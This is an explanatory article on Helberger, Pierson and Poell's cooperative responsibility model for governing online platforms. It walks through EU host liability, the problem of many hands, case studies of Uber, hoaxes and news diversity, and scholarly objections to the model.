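# Helberger, Pierson and Poell's cooperative responsibility model for online platforms

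## The problem: no single party controls what happens on a platform

Cooperative responsibility is a proposal for governing online platforms by dividing responsibility for public values among platform companies, users and governments. Helberger, Pierson and Poell proposed it in *Governing online platforms* (2018), an article in *The Information Society*. Public values are the goods a society wants its public life to secure, such as free expression, media diversity, safety, transparency and equal treatment. An online platform is a service that enables and steers interaction between its users by collecting, processing and circulating their data. This definition covers Uber, Airbnb and the online course provider Coursera as well as Facebook and Twitter.

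The three authors come from different disciplines. Natali Helberger was at the Institute for Information Law at the University of Amsterdam, Jo Pierson was in a media and technology research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and Thomas Poell was in the department of media studies in Amsterdam. They submitted the article in February 2017, three months after a US presidential election had made false news on social media a political issue. The journal published it online on 27 December 2017 and in print in 2018.

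For most of the twentieth century, state institutions in Western Europe were mainly responsible for organising public space and protecting public values. Economic liberalisation and the privatisation of public services had weakened this arrangement well before platforms arrived, and Helberger and colleagues argue that platforms are speeding this up. People can now publish news, find a ride or take a course with very little visible help from a public institution. Admirers of this "participatory culture" and "sharing economy" expected ordinary people to become producers of public goods. Helberger and colleagues think platforms have not met this expectation, and that in many cases they expose public values to more market pressure than before.

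They therefore want platforms to take on part of the work of protecting these values, but it is hard to say which part. The dominant platforms are American companies that make design decisions for the whole world, and outsiders cannot see how their algorithms work. Users are also responsible for much of what happens on a platform, but they know far less than the company about how the service operates. The article's question is where the platform's responsibility ends and the user's begins.

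### Host or editor

When the article appeared, much of the debate about platforms concerned the host-editor dichotomy. Platforms were classed either as hosts, with limited liability for what their users posted, or as editors, with full legal responsibility for it.

The rules for hosts come from the EU's e-Commerce Directive of June 2000, which predates Facebook by almost four years. Under Article 14, a company that stores information at a user's request is not liable for that information if it has no actual knowledge of illegal activity or information. Where someone claims damages, the company must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. A company that gains such knowledge or awareness is still not liable if it acts "expeditiously" to remove the material or block access to it. Article 15 forbids member states to impose a general obligation on hosts to monitor what they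 store or to search for signs of illegal activity.

In practice, a host can wait for a report before it acts. If a user posts a defamatory claim and the victim reports it, the report may well give the host the knowledge required by Article 14, and the host must then act quickly or lose its protection. Before the report, the host is not liable unless it already knew of facts that made the illegality plain. A court can order removal whether or not the host has this knowledge. The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 regulation on online intermediaries, keeps the exemption in nearly the same words, as Prighter's *Liability of Providers of Intermediary Services* shows.

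"Editor" is a term from media law for someone who selects what appears and is responsible for all of it. The Directive's liability articles don't use the word. A platform that fails the test in Article 14 loses a protection, but this does not by itself make it an editor. Other law then determines what the platform owes and to whom.

Much depended on how passive a service had to be to count as a host. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Directive's articles, describes the exempt activity as "of a mere technical, automatic and passive nature". In a case about advertising on a search engine, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the company had played an "active role" that gave it knowledge of, or control over, the data it stored (quoted in a Masaryk University law handout). This test is hard to apply to a social network. The network ranks and recommends posts, so it is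 hardly passive, but it can rank them automatically without anyone at the company knowing what a given post contains.

The Directive was somewhat less black-and-white than the debate about it. Another of its recitals allows member states to impose reasonable "duties of care" on hosts to detect and prevent certain types of illegal activity. But these duties cover only illegal activity, and many of the values that concern Helberger and colleagues can be harmed without anyone breaking the law.

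### Why neither label fits: the example of media diversity

Helberger, Pierson and Poell's main example is media diversity. By 2016, Facebook and Twitter had become the primary source of news for many internet users, so there were good reasons to expect them to respect the principle that the public should encounter a range of sources and opinions. The Directive was no obstacle to this, because its first article leaves measures to defend pluralism unaffected.

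Traditional safeguards for media diversity depend on an editor. Someone composes a broadcast schedule or a front page, and a regulator can require that person to include a missing point of view. Helberger and colleagues consider some of these safeguards unworkable for social networks, because the networks only partly control how content is distributed.

Users, their friends and the platform's algorithms all shape a news feed. A user chooses friends, who post and share some things and not others, and the user reads only part of what arrives. The algorithms use all of these choices to select what the user sees next, and the user's response influences the selection after that. If the feed ends up one-sided, the cause may be a circle of like-minded friends, the user's own reading habits, or a ranking rule that favours whatever is already popular. Most likely it is a mixture, and nobody can say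 with confidence how much each contributed.

Calling a platform a host ignores how it ranks content, but calling it an editor makes it responsible for friendships and reading habits that it did not choose. Helberger, Pierson and Poell argue that platforms shape what users do to a very large extent but do not determine it. Because users at least partly cause the problems of diversity and consumer protection on platforms, they argue, at least part of the remedy has to come from users.

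### The problem of many hands

Helberger and colleagues borrow a concept from political theory to describe this situation. The problem of many hands arises when so many parties contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible for what. Dennis Thompson introduced it in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) to describe modern government, where many officials contribute in many ways to a single policy. The usual responses were to hold someone higher in the hierarchy responsible or to hold the group responsible as a whole. Thompson objected that both distort the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask what each person had caused and willed.

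Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, holds that a person is responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions are a cause of it, provided they did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. These criteria are hard to apply in a large organisation, where each contribution may be small and the people who knew of a defect may not have been the ones with the power to repair it. People who bear some responsibility are then less likely to notice it, and others are less likely to hold them to it. Even if every individual is blamed for exactly what they did, the damage from an oil spill or a financial crisis can exceed the sum of their faults.

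Climate change is the standard example outside government. *Collective Responsibility in the Cooperative Governance of Climate Change* (Piazza, 2021) starts from the ethical literature that analyses it in this way. One person's driving or heating makes no noticeable difference to the climate, and no driver intends to warm the planet, but everyone's driving and heating together do great harm. Anyone who is blamed can point to millions of others who did the same. Hindriks (2022) groups global warming with overgrazing and deforestation as problems that people can solve only if several of them contribute.

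Philosophers have defined the problem of many hands in more than one way, and the choice matters for platforms. In a 2012 article on climate change that Helberger and colleagues quote, Ibo van de Poel and colleagues called it a "morally problematic gap in the distribution of responsibility". Van de Poel and other authors later used a stricter definition in the book *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book's definition applies only where a collective is morally responsible for an outcome and none of its individual members is. A ministry or an oil company can be such a collective, but it is much less clear that Facebook, its users and several dozen European governments form one. The 2012 definition requires only a gap, so it applies more easily to parties that share no organisation.

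Helberger, Pierson and Poell add a legal difficulty of their own. Even if everyone agreed that several parties were morally responsible, someone would still have to divide legal responsibility among them in a way that is fair, efficient and enforceable.

### Blame for the past and duties for the future

Responsibility can be backward-looking or forward-looking. Backward-looking responsibility means being answerable or blameworthy for something that has already happened, as a driver is after causing a crash. Forward-looking responsibility means having a duty to bring something about or prevent it. A parent, for example, is responsible for a child's safety whether or not anything has gone wrong.

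With many hands the distinction is useful, because a forward-looking duty does not require a culprit. Nobody needs to establish who made a news feed one-sided before asking who could make it more varied. (The authors are not entirely consistent about this. At one point they put the prevention of bad outcomes under "backward looking", although their own note defines that term as blameworthiness for past actions.)

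To decide who has such duties, Helberger and colleagues draw on the philosopher Jessica Nihlén Fahlquist's 2009 work on responsibility for environmental problems. Fahlquist described a common intuition that a person or institution with the capacity, power and resources to help solve a social problem has a responsibility to do so. Helberger and colleagues adopt this intuition as a principle and do not argue for it separately.

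The principle also applies to ordinary users. A platform would become a better place if many users stopped passing on hate speech or took more care with friends' data, but one user cannot achieve this alone. Helberger and colleagues expect only a fraction of users to act, and they point out that some are much better placed to do so than others, because they are better informed, understand the media better or have a reasonable alternative to the service. They warn against imagining a "generic active consumer". It is fair to blame users, or to give them duties for the future, only if they have enough capacity, knowledge and freedom.

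Fahlquist adds that the more institutions have done to meet their own forward-looking responsibilities, the more reasonable it is to hold individuals responsible, for the past as well as the future. How much we can ask of platform users therefore depends on what institutions have already done. If a service gives its users no practical way to find other points of view, it is hard to blame them for reading a narrow range of news.

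### Why the law looks for one central actor

European law, by contrast, mostly holds one central actor responsible: an editor for a publication, an employer for working conditions, a supplier for a service, or a data controller (the organisation that decides how and why to process personal data) for privacy. Helberger and colleagues explain that this actor is often the source of the risk or harm, or controls the resource from which legal duties arise. A regulator can also monitor one company more easily, quickly and cheaply than a very large number of individuals. A user who posts hate speech is closer to the source of the problem than the platform is, but pursuing such users one at a time is slow and cumbersome.

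Users sometimes have no duty that anyone could enforce. They have no legal or moral obligation to read varied news, or to read privacy policies and terms of use. If they skip these and harm follows, they haven't breached any duty that a court could act on.

These reasons make sense when the central actor controls the outcome, as a newspaper editor largely does. Platforms make their money by stimulating and capturing other people's activity, and their design gives them only partial control over it. Holding one company accountable is still just as convenient, but the company can no longer bring about the whole outcome by itself.

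### The argument in steps

The reasoning behind cooperative responsibility comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Several parties produce or erode public values on platforms. Companies build the infrastructure, users decide what to share, and states write the rules under which both operate.
2. None of these parties controls the outcome enough to bear full responsibility for it.
3. Legislators nevertheless tend to place responsibility on one central actor, such as an editor, an employer or a data controller.
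4. Those who have the capacity, power and resources to help solve a social problem have a duty to do so.
5. Platforms, users and governments should therefore divide the responsibility among themselves, within a framework that governments set.

The argument depends mostly on Fahlquist's principle, which ties duties to capacity. Without it, one could just as well conclude that nobody is responsible, because no party has full control. This is the gap that van de Poel and colleagues had in mind. The principle fills it because all three parties have some capacity. The premise about legislators explains why existing law does not already produce the division of responsibility that Helberger, Pierson and Poell want.

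Governments share the responsibility with the other parties, and they also have to create the legal and policy framework that enables and enforces this sharing. Helberger and colleagues do not expect platforms and users to divide responsibility fairly without such a framework.

Each party's share of responsibility depends on what platforms and users know and can do, and also on economic and social gains, incentives and efficiency, so the premises alone do not determine it. Helberger and colleagues expect these shares to vary by sector and by case, so they examine ride-hailing, contentious posts and media diversity separately.

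## How the model divides responsibility, tested on three cases

Under cooperative responsibility, Helberger and colleagues give platforms, users and governments different kinds of responsibility, each according to its role and capacity.

Platforms have organisational and design responsibility. They must organise the service so that users are able, and likely, to act responsibly on it. This is in addition to ordinary duties such as complying with data protection law and takedown requests. The most obvious part is informing users. eBay, for example, built a Seller Centre with tutorials on selling, taking pictures, legal issues and protecting one's reputation.

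Users are expected to participate actively and are responsible for how they behave. They should take care with friends' data, avoid cheating, warn others about flawed services and share varied content. They can also pressure companies and governments by voting for better privacy laws, joining a civil society organisation, petitioning for a technical feature or moving to another service.

In the model, governments set the framework. They turn abstract values such as transparency or diversity into targets, leave platforms some room to find technical ways to meet them, monitor compliance and act if necessary. Helberger, Pierson and Poell want governments to treat platforms and users as partners in regulation and, ideally, to do this work in dialogue with them.

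The model leaves platforms some freedom, which makes it look a little like self-regulation, where companies write their own rules and check their own compliance. But in this model, governments set the targets and can enforce them. Helberger and colleagues want companies to experiment, but they don't want public policy to depend entirely on what companies volunteer to do.

The word "cooperative" can also lead readers to confuse the model with platform cooperatives, which are owned by their users. *The Strategic Guide to Responsible Platform Business* (2021), from HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, lists co-governance and cooperative governance as separate alternatives to running a platform autocratically. HIIG's *Owning platforms* argues for cooperatives because they can strengthen their members' economic autonomy. Cooperative responsibility would not change who owns a platform.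 Facebook would still belong to its shareholders, while its users would take on duties and gain a say in how it is run.

### What users owe, and when

Helberger and colleagues suggest judging how much we can ask of users by checking whether they have the knowledge and skills to act, whether they have real alternatives, and whether they can influence platforms and governments through political parties and civil society. Someone whose friends all use one network has no real alternative to it, even if a dozen others exist.

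The article makes users' duties depend on these conditions in two versions, one strict and one loose. In the strict version, users owe nothing until platforms and authorities have created the conditions. The loose version is Fahlquist's principle that users' responsibility grows as institutions do more. The two versions lead to different conclusions when a platform has done only part of its job. Helberger, Pierson and Poell use the loose version in the Uber case. Because Uber had started to inform drivers about serving disabled passengers, they consider it "more reasonable" to hold drivers responsible too.

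### Prospective design responsibility

The platform's share of responsibility is based on another of Dennis Thompson's ideas, prospective design responsibility. This is the duty to design an organisation so that the people in it are likely to act responsibly.

Thompson would begin with an investigation that separates defects in the organisation from mistakes by individuals. Specific overseers would then be accountable for monitoring the organisation's structure and for changing it or recommending changes. If the organisation failed again, it would be clear who was to blame for leaving the defect in place, even if many people had contributed to the failure. Thompson admits the irony of solving the problem of many hands by involving more people.

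One of Thompson's cases is the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The American agency that regulated offshore drilling also had to promote it, and Thompson concludes that designers should give conflicting tasks to different bodies. By the same reasoning, a social network that earns advertising revenue from viral posts is badly placed to be the only judge of whether its ranking spreads too many hoaxes.

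Helberger and colleagues extend the idea from government offices to software. They argue that design choices allocate responsibility on a platform, as laws and procedures do within an institution, because these choices steer how people complain, review, share and object. They propose reviewing recommendation algorithms, flagging mechanisms and the incentives for users to engage with content. They also want governments to create oversight mechanisms, but leave out Thompson's requirement that particular people be named to oversee the design.

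The flag, a button or menu for reporting posts, shows how much a small design choice can matter. Crawford and Gillespie (2014), in *What is a flag for?*, describe it as a way for platforms to cope with huge collections of posts and a justification for removing some of them. Tushnet (2014), in *Reading list*, quotes a description of flags as offering only "a narrow vocabulary of complaint". Users can object to a post, but they have little room to say how serious the problem is or to dispute the rule, and they can't flag a post as troubling but worth keeping.

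*Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), a later study of people who flag posts, supports the point, noting that platforms often design flags without enough thought for those who rely on them. According to a summary of the study by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Facebook gave users an inbox where they could follow what happened to their reports, while YouTube only thanked them. Facebook's design gives users who are expected to help with moderation a better chance of learning whether their reports do any good.

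Design responsibility applies to recommendation algorithms in the same way. An algorithm that favours popular posts makes unusual opinions harder to come across, even for open-minded users. Terms of use matter because companies use them to divide responsibility between themselves and their users, and may do so unfairly. In its contract with American drivers, for instance, Uber described itself as "a technology services provider that does not provide transportation service".

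### The four steps

Helberger and colleagues set out a procedure for dividing responsibility in a given sector:

1. The parties collectively define the public values at stake in the activity.
2. Each party accepts that it has a role in realising these values. The parties include advertisers and others as well as platforms, users and governments.
3. The parties deliberate in public until they agree on how to advance the values.
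4. They turn the agreement into regulations, codes of conduct, terms of use and technology.

In each of its three cases, the article asks whether spreading responsibility could work better than leaving it with one party.

### Uber: transparency and equal treatment

Helberger and colleagues dispute Uber's portrayal of itself as a neutral intermediary between drivers and riders, citing a nine-month study of drivers by Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark. Drivers had 15 seconds to respond to a ride request and could see neither the fare nor the destination before accepting. Drivers who accepted fewer than 80% to 95% of requests, depending on the city, risked "deactivation", meaning suspension or permanent removal from the platform.

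The published study, *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016), gives the required rate less precisely ("such as 80% or 90%") and shows how drivers could lose money by accepting rides blind. In Savannah, Georgia, the minimum fare in September 2015 was $5. Uber took a $1 fee and at least 20% of the remaining $4, which left the driver with no more than $3.20 before fuel and other expenses. *Uber's 'Partner-Bosses'* (Rosenblat, 2016) reports that the system locked drivers out for periods such as 10 or 30 minutes if they declined too many rides.

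Rosenblat and Stark collected about 1,350 items, mostly from five online drivers' forums, and interviewed seven drivers. They warn that people who post in such forums may be more opinionated or have had more trouble than other drivers. This limits what we can learn from the study about how drivers felt, but the countdown and the hidden fare were features of the app itself. Acceptance thresholds are still in use. In *The New Architecture of Control*, Wu (2026) lists them and automatic deactivation among the functions of simple rule-based systems for managing workers.

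Uber also resisted responsibility for equal treatment. When blind and disabled passengers sued it in the United States, the company argued that the Americans with Disabilities Act did not apply to it because it was not a taxi company. It did take some steps, such as offering one service with wheelchair-accessible vehicles and another with drivers trained to assist older and disabled people. Helberger and colleagues count these as examples of prospective design responsibility, but want Uber to go further with mandatory driver training, sufficient insurance and a fair minimum wage.

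Helberger, Pierson and Poell ask drivers to drive safely, not discriminate against riders, and resist unfair conditions, as American drivers had done in street rallies and a nationwide protest. Riders should behave in an orderly way and respect drivers' property. Governments should stop Uber from exploiting information that only it has, by making it share supply and demand data with drivers and traffic data with the authorities. New York City had already asked Uber for data on when and where it dropped off passengers, and the company had refused.

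The model fits discrimination against disabled passengers better than it fits pay. A driver who turns away a passenger with a guide dog has done something wrong that Uber did not directly choose, so it makes sense to divide responsibility between the driver and Uber. But Uber set the fares, hid them and penalised refusals, and it is hard to see what riders or drivers contributed to that.

The case also involves a conflict between values. Hiding the destination stops drivers from refusing riders going to a poor neighbourhood. Showing it would make the service more transparent for drivers but perhaps less equal for riders. Helberger and colleagues mention this conflict in a note but do not say which value should prevail.

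### Contentious content: hoaxes and flags

The second case covers false news, rumours, threats, hate speech and extremist propaganda on social media. During the 2016 US election, teenagers in Macedonia used Facebook and Twitter to spread invented stories favouring Donald Trump. BuzzFeed News' *Viral Fake Election News Outperformed Real News on Facebook* found that a false quotation attributed to Hillary Clinton, published on a Macedonian site, received more than 481,000 engagements.

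In the three months before the vote, the 20 most successful false stories received about 8.7 million shares, reactions and comments on Facebook, while the 20 most successful stories from major news sites received just under 7.4 million, according to The Independent's *Facebook fake news performed better than real stories during the election*. These figures measure activity around a few top stories, not how many people believed them or what share of all election news was false.

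Estimates of the scale of Facebook's fake news problem also depend on what counts as false. *The scale of Facebook's problem depends upon how 'fake news' is classified* repeated an earlier analysis for the 2020 election. Under the earlier classification, which included extremely partisan sites as well as hoax sites, the problem had become worse, but its size changed with the definition. This supports Helberger and colleagues' argument that a large middle ground lies between deliberate deceit and factual reporting. They similarly argue that what one person considers extremist propaganda may be legitimate protest to another.

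A hoax spreads only if many people pass it on, so Helberger, Pierson and Poell hold that users who like or share it, or who see it and do not flag it, are partly responsible for its circulation, along with the teenagers. Expecting users to flag the hoaxes they see is demanding. Flagging can also be abused, because organised groups can report a person's posts in bulk to get them removed.

Platforms earned advertising revenue from viral hoaxes but also feared alienating their wider audience. After the election, Google banned almost 200 publishers from its advertising network, and Facebook changed its Trending Topics feature to promote reliable news. Platforms have also removed too much, including pictures of breastfeeding and of victims of state violence. Some had set up advisory bodies with civil society organisations, such as Twitter's Trust and Safety Council. Helberger and colleagues doubt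 that these bodies help ordinary users take part, because the public learned little about their discussions.

Germany and the UK were exploring ways to force companies to remove misinformation quickly. Helberger, Pierson and Poell recommend that governments instead organise an open public deliberation on what counts as harmful and how to regulate it. They do not trust any party to settle this alone, because governments may threaten free speech, companies have commercial interests, and users often lack the knowledge or the means to monitor themselves.

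### Diverse content: rankings and buttons

In the third case, Helberger and colleagues first broaden the definition of diversity. Traditional media policy focuses on whether varied content from varied sources is available. Diversity is valuable because it improves democratic debate, so they also consider whether people engage with what they see and meet people unlike themselves.

Besides reading widely, users can contribute to diversity by publishing, commenting, recommending articles to others and choosing a varied circle of contacts. Helberger, Pierson and Poell assume "for the sake of the argument" that we can reasonably expect users to care about diversity, but they offer no evidence that most users do.

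Helberger, Pierson and Poell think platforms should create opportunities for users to encounter diverse news, rather than put together a balanced diet for them. They do not trust opaque, profit-driven companies to decide what a healthy news diet contains. A network could let users choose between recommendation logics, such as one that highlights what is popular among their friends and one that presents different perspectives on an issue, including unpopular ones. It could also add buttons such as "I disagree" or "You should also read this" alongside "like". Facebook suggested pages similar to those a user already followed, and it could also suggest pages with a contrasting viewpoint.

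The role for governments is less detailed. Media policymakers should stress the importance of diversity on social networks and develop a conception of it that accounts for how people find and share news there. The article's general model requires targets and monitoring, but this case contains no example of either.

### A worked example: a news-feed recommender

Helberger and colleagues never take one of their cases through all four steps, so the following example does, using invented details and numbers. Suppose a social network in a European country ranks posts by how likely each user is to click on them, and the media regulator worries that people see little news from outside their usual sources.

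The parties begin by defining the value. They could count outlets, measure the range of opinions, or look at whether people who disagree ever reply to each other. Under the model, counting outlets is not enough, since the purpose is better debate. The parties settle on the modest aim that people who get news on the network should regularly see views they do not usually see. The model gives no way to decide how often "regularly" is.

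Next, each party accepts a role. The company is responsible for the ranking and its controls, users for trying the controls and recommending good articles, and the regulator for setting a target and monitoring. Publishers agree to supply the articles. A company that denies being a media service, as Facebook did, may not accept its role willingly, so the regulator may need legal powers even at this early stage.

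The third step is public deliberation, where the company has a large advantage because only its engineers know what the ranking does. It may not want to share that knowledge. When researchers found signs in 2020 that Instagram's algorithm favoured semi-nude photos, Facebook declined to answer their questions or provide data, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Governing Platforms*. The regulator in this example would therefore have to require disclosure before the talks began, which is consistent with the model's call for an open and transparent process.

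If the talks succeed, the company offers a second ranking alongside the existing one, with a clearly visible switch between them. In the second ranking, at least two in every ten news posts come from outlets that the user has not opened in the past month, and the company selects these posts to present a different view of the same issues. In the fourth step, a regulation requires the switch and a yearly audit, a code of conduct sets out how to measure the two-in-ten minimum, the terms of use explain both rankings in plain language, and engineers build the switch and a "You should also read this" button.

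Under the model, a company that hides the switch deep in a menu is at fault, and nobody can fairly blame users for a narrow feed. If the switch is easy to find, the company does not have to answer for the reading habits of an individual user who ignores it. The regulator may decide what the second ranking has to achieve, but should leave the company some freedom in how to achieve it.

The model is less helpful if nine in ten users never switch to the second ranking. The company has built what it promised and users have broken no law, but most people still see the same news as before. The regulator could ask the company to make the second ranking the default, which would favour diversity over what users seem to prefer. The model has no rule for choosing between these values. It also doesn't settle conflicts between its own cases. For example, a ranking that promotes unpopular views may also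 promote more hoaxes.

The largest gap is in the third step, which assumes that the parties can agree. The article has no procedure for what happens if they don't. Publishers might demand five posts in ten, while the company offers one and users' organisations disagree among themselves. Helberger, Pierson and Poell allow governments to act when platforms miss their targets, but they also warn against unilateral government regulation of public communication. If the regulator imposes three in ten, that could count as the action they allow or the regulation they warn against. If it imposes nothing, the company keeps its old ranking, so the company has a good reason to prolong the talks.

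Thompson saw a similar difficulty when several overseers have equal rank, and suggested rules for which body takes priority in a conflict. Helberger and colleagues borrow Thompson's idea of design responsibility but leave out these priority rules. Such a rule could let the regulator set the number if the parties had not agreed within a year. This would give the company a reason to bargain, but the regulator would have the final say on how diverse a news feed must be.

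## How scholars have used the model and what they object to

Some later scholars draw only on the 2018 article's description of the problem, while others use the model itself.

In *What is Platform Governance?* (2019), Gorwa adopts the article's description of responsibility as divided among companies, users and governments, but not its proposal for dividing the work, and adds that the right balance is still an open question. Gorwa later quotes the article's remark that platform governance is "ultimately a political question" to argue that political scientists should contribute more to the debate. In the original, the remark supports a narrower point, that users can influence platforms indirectly by voting and lobbying.

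In *The post-editorial control era*, van Drunen (2020) uses the whole model to evaluate the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, the EU's law on television and video services.

*Responsibility for Platform Problems* (Wals 2024), a philosophy dissertation from Groningen, discusses many of the same issues as the 2018 article without citing it. It examines how to respond to harms and injustices caused by Uber and Airbnb, with one chapter on the platforms' control and another on users and their "many hands". Jessica Nihlén Fahlquist, whose principle about capacity and duty supports the article's argument, sat on the dissertation's assessment committee. The overlap probably comes from shared philosophical sources, so the dissertation is not evidence of the model's influence.

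Helberger and Poell have since returned to the subject with three co-authors. *Shared responsibility, unequal power* (Papaevangelou, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) examines the limits of multi-stakeholderism, the practice of making policy jointly with companies, governments and civil society, in the EU's digital rules. Its title also sums up a common objection to governing by deliberation.

### Is control really shared?

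The model's first two premises are that several parties shape what happens on a platform and that none of them controls it enough to bear full responsibility. A critic could accept that users contribute but object that the company decides whether and how their contributions count. A "like" changes what other people see only because the company uses it as a ranking signal, and the company can give likes less weight without asking anyone.

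In April 2016, for example, Uber began to replace surge pricing, which temporarily raised fares in busy areas, with fares that riders saw before they requested a ride. In some American markets, it then used machine learning to estimate how much customers would pay for a particular route at a particular time. Helberger and colleagues explain that a rider travelling between two wealthy neighbourhoods might pay more than one heading to a poorer area, even if distance, traffic and demand were the same. Uber still paid drivers by distance and time. Riders' past behaviour presumably fed into the estimates, but Uber alone decided how to use that data.

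Helberger, Pierson and Poell would reply that platforms are also responsible for their design. Uber is responsible for its pricing formula, while riders are responsible only for how they behave in the car. This division is reasonable, but it gives the company a much larger share of the responsibility than the word "cooperative" suggests. The objection is weaker where users supply the content, because a user chooses to write a hateful comment, even though the company can make it more or less visible.

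The third premise, that legislators tend to put responsibility on one central actor, was still a fair description two years later. In *The Political Power of Platforms*, Helberger (2020) reviewed new German, French and British initiatives and found that most, if not all, relied on additional obligations for platforms.

Legislators are not necessarily wrong to make one party responsible. Helberger and colleagues report that British courts had obliged Uber to take on an employer's responsibility, while courts in countries such as Belgium had ruled that drivers were contractors. A driver with a legal employer can bring a claim against it without waiting for public deliberation. The model leaves platforms' ordinary legal obligations in place, but it has no test for when one responsible party is enough. Helberger and colleagues draw on risk management theory, in which a risk can be reduced, shifted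 to someone else or spread, and they favour spreading it in all three of their cases.

### Can users act, and will they?

The fourth premise ties duties to capacity, but most users have little. Van Dijck (2021) points out in *Governing trust in European platform societies* that automated systems such as news recommenders are often too complex for users to understand, and that even their designers may not fully understand them. People who use Facebook's family of services would also find it very hard to switch to another network.

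Users also have little incentive to do their part. Philosophers call this the inefficacy problem, which Wals discusses in the chapter on platform users. If one person's action makes no difference to the outcome, it is hard to say why they should act. Suppose a hoax reaches a million people and the platform reviews a post once a thousand of them have flagged it. One user's flag then makes a difference only if exactly 999 others flag the post. Everyone has a reason to leave the flagging to others, and if enough people do, the platform never reviews the hoax.

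Helberger and colleagues anticipate part of this, since they expect only some users to act and attach conditions to users' duties. Pierson's later research gives some support to the idea that users can act. According to van Dijck's summary, Pierson found that people feel compelled to use messaging apps whose controls they can hardly know, yet can still intervene, for instance by switching apps. Switching is easier if their contacts are willing to move too.

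The article's design proposals address the incentive problem better. Helberger and colleagues suggest giving more prominence to tools that show people their filter bubbles, such as BuzzFeed's "Outside Your Bubble", and adding functions such as "Discover people with a different view". They also cite research showing that a dissenting minority can make a whole group more open to alternatives. If so, a few active users could improve a discussion for everyone, and the platform could make it easier for them to join. This may help with diversity but not much with hoaxes, because stopping a hoax requires many people to stop sharing it.

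The conditions on users' duties make the model fairer, but they also reduce users' share of responsibility. If most people lack the knowledge or the alternatives, they are excused, and in practice the platform or the government would have to do their part. This brings the model closer to the centralised approach it was meant to replace.

### Deliberation among unequal parties

The model also relies on public deliberation to reach an agreement. Cammaerts and Mansell (2020), in *Digital Platform Policy and Regulation*, contrast the traditional liberal view of such deliberation with a "radical democratic" one, which acknowledges the power relations among the participants. Papaevangelou (2021), in *The existential stakes of platform governance*, builds on their work and warns that bargaining among several parties may perpetuate existing inequalities. These objections concern multi-stakeholder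 governance in general, but they apply to the model's third step.

Papaevangelou also draws on Madeline Carr's criticism of how governments, companies and civil society jointly govern the internet. Carr argues that participants can hide their own agendas behind popular words such as "privacy" and "freedom", and that anyone who disagrees then seems to oppose freedom. The model's first step, in which the parties define the public values at stake, has the same weakness, because a company can support transparency in principle and still resist every specific request for data.

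Uber launched a free service called Movement, which showed average travel times between points in a city but left out commuting patterns and where people started and ended most of their trips. Helberger and colleagues conclude that withholding this information gave Uber leverage in its negotiations with local governments. Airbnb was more accommodating in Amsterdam, where it agreed with the city on enforcing a 60-day limit on renting out rooms and on sharing related data. Bargaining can work, but the company still decides how much to offer unless a law compels it.

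Users do not always act independently in these negotiations either. Helberger notes that Uber and Airbnb have mobilised their users to protest against laws that would regulate the companies. Some of these users may sincerely oppose the laws, but the companies decide when to ask for their help and how to describe the issue.

Helberger, Pierson and Poell reply that governments should set targets, monitor compliance and take action if necessary. Talks with a regulator who can impose a result differ from talks in a voluntary forum. This answer works only if the regulator knows enough to set a sensible target, so disclosure has to come first, as in the news-feed example.

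A related worry is that shared responsibility leaves nobody accountable. Julia Black, a scholar of regulation whose work Papaevangelou discusses, asks whether a single regulator, all the regulators, or each participant separately should be held to account when something goes wrong in a system with many regulators. Her answer is to focus on the outcomes of the system as a whole. Cooperative responsibility gives each party its own duties, so the outcome could be bad even if every party meets them.

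State monitoring can close some of this gap if the government measures outcomes as well as conduct. For example, a regulator could check both whether the company has built the promised tools and how varied people's news is. Somebody would then have to act on a poor result, and voters could blame the government if nobody did.

Users are harder to hold accountable. Papaevangelou adopts a definition of accountability in which one party explains its conduct to another that can impose consequences. For most misbehaviour on a platform, the second party is the company, which can suspend a user within minutes. Making users more accountable in this way would also give the company more authority over them.

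### The parties left for later

Helberger and colleagues acknowledge in a note that the real network is far more complex than their three parties and includes advertisers, technology developers, third-party applications, standards organisations, consumer protection agencies and labour unions. They leave these out for clarity and promise to include them in future work.

The model's omission of advertisers and unions matters in at least two of Helberger, Pierson and Poell's cases. Advertisers provided the money that made political hoaxes profitable, so they may have had more influence over the problem than any ordinary user. An Uber driver who objects to a fare has little bargaining power alone, which is the usual reason for having a union. The article mentions drivers' rallies and protests, but it doesn't give any organisation the role of negotiating for drivers.

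Gorwa uses a longer list of actors, which includes advertisers, developers and data brokers as "complementors", a term from an article that Poell co-wrote in 2018. Gorwa also counts advocacy groups, researchers and investigative journalists, because they scrutinise what platforms do. Papaevangelou wants to add citizens and news organisations to the usual trio of states, companies and non-governmental organisations. The 2018 model already includes users, and its media diversity case mentions news organisations as suppliers of content, but news organisations have no separate share of responsibility in the general scheme.

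People who never use the platform have no role in the model. Wals discusses how Airbnb can drive the "touristification" of city districts and make life worse for residents. These residents may have no account or contract with the company. Under the model, they would depend on their local government to represent them, as Amsterdam might have done in its deal with Airbnb.

### Helberger's warning about opinion power

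Helberger's 2020 article raises a more basic problem by proposing to treat social media platforms as political actors in their own right, instead of as intermediaries for other people's speech. The article began as a keynote lecture in November 2018, less than a year after the article on cooperative responsibility appeared online.

The argument uses the concept of opinion power (*Meinungsmacht*). Germany's Federal Constitutional Court coined the term for the media's ability to influence how individuals and the public form opinions. A newspaper has this power because its editor sets an agenda and the paper reaches an audience. Platforms have it mainly because they hold data about their users and have tools to direct attention and persuade people. They often sell this power to advertisers and political parties, but they can also use it for their own purposes, as Google did when it tried to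 mobilize users against new copyright laws.

Helberger adds a second kind, "systemic opinion power", which is the power to make other democratic institutions dependent. News organisations rely on platforms for audiences, data, technology and funding, which makes it harder for them to investigate platforms as they would a government. Political parties and governments also need platforms to reach voters and citizens.

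On this view, many attempts to make platforms more responsible may backfire. If a law requires a company to deal with misinformation, the company has to decide what its users can see, and it does so with official approval. Helberger argues that European initiatives make platforms more accountable to the public but also increase their power over how people form opinions. In her view, none of the national strategies aimed to create countervailing powers.

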